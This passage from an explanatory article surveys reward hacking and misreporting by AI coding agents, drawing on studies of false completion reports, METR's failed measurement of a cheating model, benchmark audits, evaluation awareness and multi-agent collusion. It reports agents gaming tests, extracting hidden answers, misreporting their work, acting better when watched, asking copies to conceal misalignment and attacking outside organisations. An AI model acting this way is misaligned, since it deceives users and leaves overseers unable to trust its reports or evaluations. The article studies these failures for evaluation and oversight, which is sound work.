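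Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A checker that looked only for false statements might have passed them.

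Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data also left relevant details out of their write-ups. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding that method and searched the starting code for its abbreviation, but its write-up did not mention the method. Owen and Bye leave open whether Sol's and Fable 5's reruns reflect intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

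### Mistake, lost record, habit or deceit

A coding agent may report unfinished work as finished because it misread the results, lost track of what it did, learned in training to sound as if it had finished, or set out to deceive the user. These causes call for different remedies, but any of them could produce the same false report.

If agents were only making honest mistakes, they should sometimes report their work as worse than it is. Neither Zhang nor Smyth and colleagues counted such reports, so their results can't test this. Evidence of what the agent knew is more direct. The agent that deleted a test had just noted the deletion in its reasoning, and Fable 5 had described the purpose of its reruns, so a simple misreading can't explain either case. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found the same pattern in tests that broke agents' tools or removed files they needed. The agents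 often knew they lacked the information and still answered confidently. Some wrote the missing document themselves, then read and analysed it as if it were real.

A lost record is a more serious possibility in long sessions, where an agent's input may no longer include its early steps. Smyth and colleagues limited this risk by choosing files that fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests that compares agents' reports with their actions, found that longer runs did not consistently involve more deception, which is evidence against forgetting as the main cause. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of the objections in their study to lost context, but could not determine a cause for nearly half of the false reports.

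Lost information may matter more when an agent delegates parts of its work to other agents, called subagents, and sees only what they report back. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to delegate and forbade others to. The Claude models more often opened every file when they delegated. But in the runs where they still missed some files, delegation made them more likely to mislead. The main agent may have passed on a subagent's claim that it could not check. Or delegation may have helped complete the easier reviews, so the ones left incomplete were harder. Giving the main agent an automatic list of the opened files just before it writes its report would help show which explanation is right.

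Agents may learn the habit of reporting success falsely from the way developers score their work. A grader that sees only the final message may rate a report that claims to be complete above one that admits a gap, much as Wen and colleagues' reviewers approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the habit could also form if the training tasks were so easy that the model always did what it reported. Training would then never penalise a false claim, and false claims would appear only on harder tasks.

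In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes training coding agents that would guess in their reasoning which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy tests, and declare the task done as soon as those passed. They did not tamper with anything or hard-code answers. Better example data or a crude rule that forced the agent to continue helped a lot, but Fu does not claim to know the cause.

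According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI also blamed training for o3's false claims about its own actions, because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't show that the remedy failed, since the reviews were possible to finish, and a model may learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early.

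An agent that knows the truth and leaves it out is deceitful only if it chooses the false report because of what the reader would then believe. The reasoning in the deleted-test session does not show this. In it, the agent went straight from noting the deletion to writing a brief summary and marking the task complete, without considering what the user would think. That looks more like habit than a plan, although reasoning text does not always include everything that influenced the model.

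Two benchmarks from October 2026 test whether agents lie more when they have a reason to. *DecepEval* gave agents the same tasks with neutral instructions and with added incentives, and agents made false reports more often with the incentives in all three task groups. In one case, the instructions included a warning that an honest report of unchanged code would bring an immediate penalty. *AgentDecept* paired 477 task versions that put pressure on the agent with matched versions that did not. Deceptive reports were concentrated in tasks with orders from someone in authority and in tasks with corrupted tools or files.

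These comparisons show that false reports vary with circumstances, which is evidence against a completely fixed habit. The comparisons are weaker evidence of deceit, because some of the instructions added in *DecepEval* urged the agent to report success, so an agent could report falsely by following them. *AgentDecept* also tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Its detectors could distinguish deceptive runs from the others, but they missed many deceptive runs under a strict limit on false alarms.

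The method Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could give a clearer answer about why agents report success falsely. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents claiming that its reports are compared with a full log of its actions, and another on documents claiming that the reader sees only the report. If the false reports came from a fixed habit of describing work as finished, or from losing track of the work, both copies should overclaim equally often. If only the copy that expects its log to be read became honest, the false reports would depend on how likely the model thinks it is to be caught.

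## Evaluations in 2026 whose results cheating made unusable

When METR evaluated o3 in 2025, it scored successful reward hacks as failures and still got a usable estimate of the model's ability. In June 2026 it followed the same procedure with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released, but did not trust the resulting estimate. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate of Sol's ability depended mostly on how it treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

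### How METR measures a time horizon

METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced in March 2025. The time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model would complete half the time. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

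METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. The model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

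Before fitting the curve, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may contain reward hacks, and several people review them. An invented example shows why their decisions matter so much. Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on tasks of each of three lengths, and the model cheats only on the longest:

| Length of task | Honest successes | Failures | Cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
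| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If the evaluator counts the four cheating runs as failures, the curve crosses 50% at about 8 hours. If it drops them, the curve crosses at about 14 hours. If it counts them as successes, the model's success rate is 70% on both 4-hour and 16-hour tasks, so the curve falls slowly and crosses 50% at about 80 hours. That is five times the length of the longest task, so the evaluation did not test how the model would do on an 80-hour task.

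### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR got a similar spread from real runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours would equal about 32 months of progress.

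METR defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that task wording and the prompts in its agent software also affect how often a model cheats.

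Each way of handling these runs has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual method, can make a model look weaker than it is, as it may have done with o3. It can also make a model look stronger, because any cheating that METR misses still counts as success. Counting cheating as success measures the model's skill at finding holes in METR's tests along with its skill at the tasks. Dropping the runs avoids both problems but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about a model this capable.

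METR's task suite was already close to its limits. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. In May it warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and even the 11.3-hour estimate has an interval that extends far beyond 16. Time horizons are also an uneven scale of capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon of 270 hours would therefore not mean that Sol was 24 times as capable as a model with a time horizon of 11.3 hours.

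METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still judged, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own numbers instead of an independent measurement, and cheating could have inflated those numbers too. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. It said the review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

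METR was still reporting this difficulty in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented its evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Why open cheating partly reassured METR

Although the cheating spoiled the measurement, METR thought it was a good sign that the cheating was easy to see. OpenAI had told METR about several kinds of misbehaviour it had caught in Sol, including cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR reasoned that a company able to catch and report these problems would probably also catch more dangerous ones, such as a model systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developer's aims. It credited OpenAI with closely monitoring internal use of the model and with not penalising what the model wrote in its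 chain of thought. OpenAI's earlier experiments had shown that such a penalty can teach a model to cheat without saying so.

The weak point in this argument is the step from visible to hidden misbehaviour. Catching a model that cheats openly shows that the monitoring can detect open cheating, but a model pretending to be aligned would have a reason to hide its cheating. METR said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In one kind of incident that OpenAI reported, Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

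According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research also tested the model before release and found that Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing that down. The first explanation is harder to accept because METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment.

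According to Transformer, OpenAI also replayed coding tasks from its own employees and found that in about 0.25% of them, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as inventing research results. This rate does not conflict with METR's results, because the tasks were very different. METR's tasks are long and hard, and a model that can't finish one has more reason to look for another way to pass.

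### Attempts on MirrorCode and BrowseComp

Cheating was also a problem in MirrorCode, a test of long tasks that Epoch AI developed with METR. An agent has to rebuild an entire program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, using elaborate methods to get at the grading material in the testing software.

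That figure counts attempts to cheat, not successes. Epoch AI has since built the benchmark to make such attempts fail. *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark in which the agent has no internet access and held-out tests make up 34% of all tests on average. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original program, so the agent cannot pass by submitting a wrapper that calls that program. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat if they could, none succeeded against the current version. An agent that keeps trying will still waste part of its budget, so a low score may partly reflect time spent looking for loopholes.

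The protection matters because the claims that rest on this benchmark are large. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimated that the same work would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. (The result failed one of 2,001 tests, so under the benchmark's rules it does not count as a full solution.)

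BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests how well a model can find information on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answers online and decoded them. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failures. Two answers are unlikely to change an average score much, but the model found them with the skill that BrowseComp was designed to measure, so evaluators can't prevent this cheating by cutting off internet access without also removing the task.

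In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on the tests.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a successor to SWE-bench Verified, with longer and more realistic programming tasks. OpenAI recommended it to other developers and says the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Many of these tasks, like the Qwen Team's training tasks, come from public projects in which somebody has already made the requested change.

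Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, checked how often agents used these published answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor had a language model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting, without telling it which had passed. By its classification, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, Opus found the accepted change or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's stored history. SWE-bench's creators had by then removed later changes from that history, but Cursor was using older copies.

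Cursor then deleted the history, blocked almost all internet access and ran the benchmark again.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open access | SWE-bench Pro, restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum reasoning) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The 63% figure makes the problem look larger than the fall in scores does. If the audited runs passed at the 87.1% rate, about 637 succeeded, and about 400 of those used a retrieved fix. But Opus had only about 100 fewer successes when its access was restricted, so it seems able to solve roughly three-quarters of the bugs whose fixes it had looked up. Even that drop may overstate the effect of cheating, since the restrictions also blocked documentation that an agent could use honestly.

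An audit by the company Datacurve supports the same conclusion. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve marked more than 12% of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs it reviewed on SWE-bench Pro as cheating, because the model had read the fix in the project's history. Yet Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's restricted test. Unless the two companies' setups differed in an important way, the model was mostly reading answers to problems it could already solve.

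Cursor stood to gain from showing that public benchmarks are unreliable, because it competes with the companies whose models it tested and has its own benchmark, CursorBench. CursorBench uses code that is not public, an approach Jain recommends. However, Cursor's own model had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says the company no longer treats that model's standard score there as reliable. Jain does not report checking the auditing model against human reviewers, so the 63% is less certain than the fall in scores, which did not depend on the auditor's judgment.

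### Whether looking up a fix is cheating

Gui rated looking for an existing fix as the mildest offence, since engineers do it too. Copying the maintainers' fix is faster than writing a new one and more likely to be right. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a reported bug, but the installed version of the program already contained the fix. The agent concluded that the bug had been fixed and looked for the solution, as a sensible colleague would have done.

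Security researchers face a similar question with capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. *CTFusion* (2026) counts an agent as cheating if it relies on a published solution to the same challenge. But it also gives its agent a search tool, because human players normally begin by searching the web for similar weaknesses. Whether the agent has cheated therefore depends on which page it finds and uses.

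The main objection to retrieved fixes is that they make the score misleading, even if nobody told the agent not to look for them. People use a SWE-bench Pro score to predict how well an agent will repair bugs that have no published fix. Jain accepts that evaluations should allow web access when they are meant to test how an agent uses everything a real project offers, provided that evaluators say so when they report the results.

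A lookup is easier to call cheating when the instructions forbid it. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set agents a task much like MirrorCode's. In one experiment, the agents had open internet access but were told not to cheat. Nine language-model judges read each run, which counted as cheating if a majority agreed. The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. For the first three models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not reliably enforce a ban on lookups, and kept the internet blocked in their main test.

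Some of the behaviour in these audits has no legitimate equivalent in engineering. One agent in Cursor's audit obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message the tests checked for, which would not have helped anyone who wanted the bug fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits against METR's hidden tests fall into the same category. Copying the maintainers' fix at least gives the user working code, and if the agent says where the fix came from, the user can discount it.

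Even without internet access, a model may know the answer from pretraining. Epoch AI says that models have probably seen the original code of MirrorCode's public programs. Agents rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others that they apparently had memorised, so memorisation does not seem to explain most of the results, but Epoch cannot rule out that it helped. An agent that recalls a bug fix breaks no rule and leaves no search in its transcript for an auditor to find, but its score is a poor guide to how well it would fix a new bug.

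## Whether more capable models exploit more

If reward hacking has grown because AI systems have become more capable, a stronger system should exploit a given faulty measure more than a weaker one. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the nine rewards they had made faulty on purpose. They trained agents of different strengths to drive cars in simulated traffic, set social-distancing rules for a city during the COVID pandemic, give insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

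### Larger agents with faulty rewards

In one traffic simulation, an agent drove a car that had to merge onto a highway. The researchers wanted everyone's journey to be short, but they rewarded the agent for a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

The agent can earn more reward by stopping because this can raise the average speed, even if it makes the average journey longer. Suppose ten cars each have to travel one kilometre. If the agent's car merges, all ten drive at 20 metres a second and the average journey takes 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 metres a second, so the average speed of all ten cars is 22.5 metres a second. If the stopped car arrives after ten minutes, the average journey takes 96 seconds.

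Pan and colleagues made their agents more capable by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control over their actions or more accurate observations. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest, depending on the task. Five of the proxies lowered the true reward, and for four of them the drop came suddenly once the networks reached a certain size, typically because the agent switched to a different strategy, as the car on the ramp did. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions, and a developer who tests only small networks gets little warning of them.

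Finer control had a similar effect. When the agent could adjust a car's acceleration more precisely, it earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In one Riverraid experiment, the two rewards rose together early in training, but then the true reward fell.

The kind of fault in the proxy also mattered. Four of the proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, and the true reward fell as networks grew for only one of these. Four others substituted one measure for another, such as speed for journey time, and the true reward fell for three of them. It also fell for the ninth, which measured speed only near the merge. One of these five failures is debatable. The COVID reward counted health and economic costs but left out political ones. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers treat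 this as a worse outcome because people may resent restrictions when few of them are visibly ill, but it could also be considered good policy.

Greater capability did no harm when the proxy and the goal happened to agree. In another Riverraid experiment, the researchers rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and measured true performance by the game's score. Larger agents shot less but survived much longer, and they scored more because the game awards points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running.

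These agents had only the reward to guide them, so any extra ability went into raising it. A more capable language model may also understand its instructions better and can more often do the work honestly, so the 2022 result may not carry over to coding agents.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, so that no program could pass the tests while following the written task. They had Claude Sonnet 4 either change one expected value in the tests, such as to 3 where the correct count is 2, or add a test that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the original repair or the unrepaired program could pass.

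The agents had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. They could still open and edit the tests, and they had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. Every pass involves cheating, so the cheating rate is the share of tasks an agent passes.

More capable models generally cheated more in the study. GPT-5, the best-performing model, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and o3 on 49%. The main exception was Anthropic's models, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

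These rates depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the contest problems with one wrong value. On contest problems with contradictory tests, both GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under looser instructions, with GPT-5 at 92%. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's only to 33%. The gap between the two models could therefore be large or almost zero, depending on how the instructions were worded.

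Zhong and colleagues also let the agents ask for human help instead of submitting code. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

### Ordinary problems with an easy way to cheat

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and left most of them solvable. Each agent worked for ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, a list of test inputs with expected answers, and the script that ran the tests. It could cheat by copying the answers into its program, having the program read them from the list, or editing the script. The researchers looked for cheating with held-out tests, language-model judges and a check for edited test files, then reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

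Nine of the problems turned out to be unfair because their tests rejected correct answers. In one problem, any pair of numbers that meets a condition is correct. For the input 1, a great many pairs meet it, but the test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1.

| | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair problems: honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
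| Fair problems: hard-coded answers or altered tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Fair problems: partial shortcuts | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Unfair problems: hard-coded answers | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

A typical partial shortcut solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for large ones, on the assumption that 0 was usually right. Gabor and colleagues classify such shortcuts as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since they might also be an agent's best effort. Counting them as reward hacking would raise Claude Code's total from 2.1% to 22.8%.

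Seven models run in the same agent software showed no significant trend in reward hacking by release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell with each release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated far more than the others on fair problems, while o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more on unfair ones.

### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer tasks. An agent builds one of 30 systems, from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). It can run visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests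 passed.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but often passed far fewer of the hidden ones. Claude Code's average gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The gap also grew with the size of the system. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

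Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that is a rough guide to programming ability. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, the opposite of the general pattern in *ImpossibleBench*, but even the strongest models had some gap.

They treat the whole gap as reward hacking because the written specification already requires everything the hidden tests check. But honest mistakes would produce the same gap, a problem that also affected Anthropic's held-out tests. In Gabor's experiment, nine solutions to fair problems passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and a review found that four of them were honest attempts with an error or a slow method. If the same is true of larger systems, part of the gap measures programming ability, which would help explain why weaker models do worse.

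### Why the benchmarks disagree

Two models that are equally willing to cheat can produce opposite results on different benchmarks. In a hypothetical example, each model tries to special-case the tests on half the tasks it can't solve honestly. The stronger model solves more tasks honestly, and its special cases work 90% of the time, against 50% for the weaker model.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
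|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks: solves honestly | 30% | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks: passes by cheating | 17.5% | 9% |
| Impossible tasks: passes by cheating | 25% | 45% |

On ordinary tasks, the stronger model cheats about half as often because it seldom needs to. On impossible tasks, it appears to cheat almost twice as often because *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful cheats, which can be difficult on SWE-bench because the program must also pass all the unaltered tests.

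Gabor's results fit this account. Of the three agents, GPT-5 cheated least on fair problems, hard-coding answers once in 145 attempts, and most on unfair ones. The account doesn't explain why stronger Claude models cheated less in *ImpossibleBench* even when an honest solution was impossible. Anthropic had trained the later models against special-casing, so their willingness to cheat probably did change. Greater capability makes cheating easier but less necessary, and a developer's training can outweigh both effects.

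### Rates at the end of 2026

The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results and describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan counts crossing such a boundary as reward hacking, along with tampering with a scorer, so its definition is broader than the one the programming benchmarks use.

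| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The smallest differences in the table mean little. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If a scenario has only five runs, one cheating run adds 0.8 points to the average, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's entire score. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty of this size could not explain the gap between 4% and 60%.

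In these scenarios, newer models from the same company tend to cheat less. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Google's fell from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models. These declines contradict the simple claim that exploits increase with capability. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but says it pays for its public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

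### A model that behaved better when told of the test

A small experiment in November gave a reason to doubt such low rates. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment where Claude Fable 5.2 was known to cheat and added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had a rate that barely changed (57% without the line and 53% with it).

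The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used one environment that was obviously a trap. From the added line, the agent could learn that it was being tested and also infer that someone would look at how it behaved, not only at whether it succeeded. Either way, Fable 5.2 responded to information that had no bearing on how to do the task.

The author's group also ran Fable 5.2 on its own set of trap environments, where it cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan gave those two models the same score, so the choice of scenarios matters here too. The attempts marked as cheating looked at first like grading errors, because Fable 5.2 falsely described its solutions as legitimate. It had reported numbers slightly different from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the code did.

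The group then tried a task from TerminalBench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The task had known flaws but was not built as a trap. Fable 5.2 exploited it by moving work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured and by tuning its code to the test data. The author concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overstates its results and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

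Anthropic has evidence that awareness of being tested is becoming more common in its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is from the same generation as Fable 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits, and a judge rated how clearly that activity linked the model's belief that it was being tested to something it chose to do. The link was clear in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

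Models may cheat either less or more when they believe they are being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested, but the engineer who replicated METR's work on o3 suspected that o3 cheated because it took the task for a game. If a model cheats because it thinks nothing real is at stake, a test could overstate how much it cheats in ordinary use.

### Frequency, sophistication and opportunity

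Stronger reward hacking could mean that models cheat more often, cheat in more elaborate ways, or have more chances to cheat. Benchmarks mostly measure how often models cheat, which depends on the chances they get. Zhong and colleagues tested the same models with different access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped Claude Opus 4.1 from editing them, its most common way of cheating, but still allowed special-casing.

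Agents can also get the opportunity to cheat from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, most cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so when the cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An agent's low rate of cheating when tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to how often it cheats in a team.

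Longer tasks also give models more opportunities and more reason to cheat. All 13 models in the Reward Hacking Benchmark cheated more on its harder tasks, and METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol came on long tasks. If developers give stronger agents longer jobs, total cheating can rise even while the rate on any fixed set of tasks falls.

There is better evidence that exploits have become more sophisticated. Rogero argues that more capable models exploit measures in more sophisticated ways, and no agent of the CoastRunners period could have done what o3 did to METR's scorers. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 and o3 divided their cheats among editing tests, special-casing them, redefining equality, and keeping a hidden count of calls so that a function could return a different result for the same input the second time. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats.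 One of those Claude models, Opus 4.1, is newer than o3, so the variety of methods does not simply increase with capability.

Teams of agents can go further than single agents. According to Faisal, during the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer. A table of cheating rates would not distinguish an agent that took part from one that hard-coded a single answer.

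### Reading a falling rate

A lower cheating rate on a benchmark may mean that a model has become less willing to cheat. Gabor and colleagues point out that the rate among Anthropic's models may instead be falling because cheating shifts to harder tasks as models learn to solve the easier ones. The stronger model in the invented example cheats on 9% of ordinary tasks. On tasks so hard that it solves only 30% honestly, it would pass 31.5% by cheating, even if it were no more willing to cheat.

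Cheats may also become harder to detect. Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in transcripts known to contain it. These monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42–65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. If a model's true cheating rate stays at 20% while the share a monitor catches falls from 88% to 50%, the measured rate drops from 17.6% to 10%. False reports like Fable 5.2's could also lower the measured rate wherever a grader relies on the agent's own account.

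Instructions can change both how often models cheat and how they do it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under it. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for published solutions to probing the system that ran the tests, which is arguably worse.

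OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges part of this problem. It warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside OpenAI's findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring. GPT-6 Astra is the predecessor of the model that now has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

Evaluators could compare models better by giving each one tasks that it solves honestly about half the time, so that a stronger model has as much reason to cheat as a weaker one. They could also run every scenario with and without a line announcing the test, as peralice did, and publish both rates. Impossible tasks are more reliable for detecting cheats that monitors miss, because passing one is evidence of cheating.

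## Sorting the cases by the four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, though the familiar wording about measures that become targets came later. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they describe four ways this happens. Sorting the cases by these mechanisms lets us compare a coding agent with the boat without relying on how clever either looks.

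### Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial

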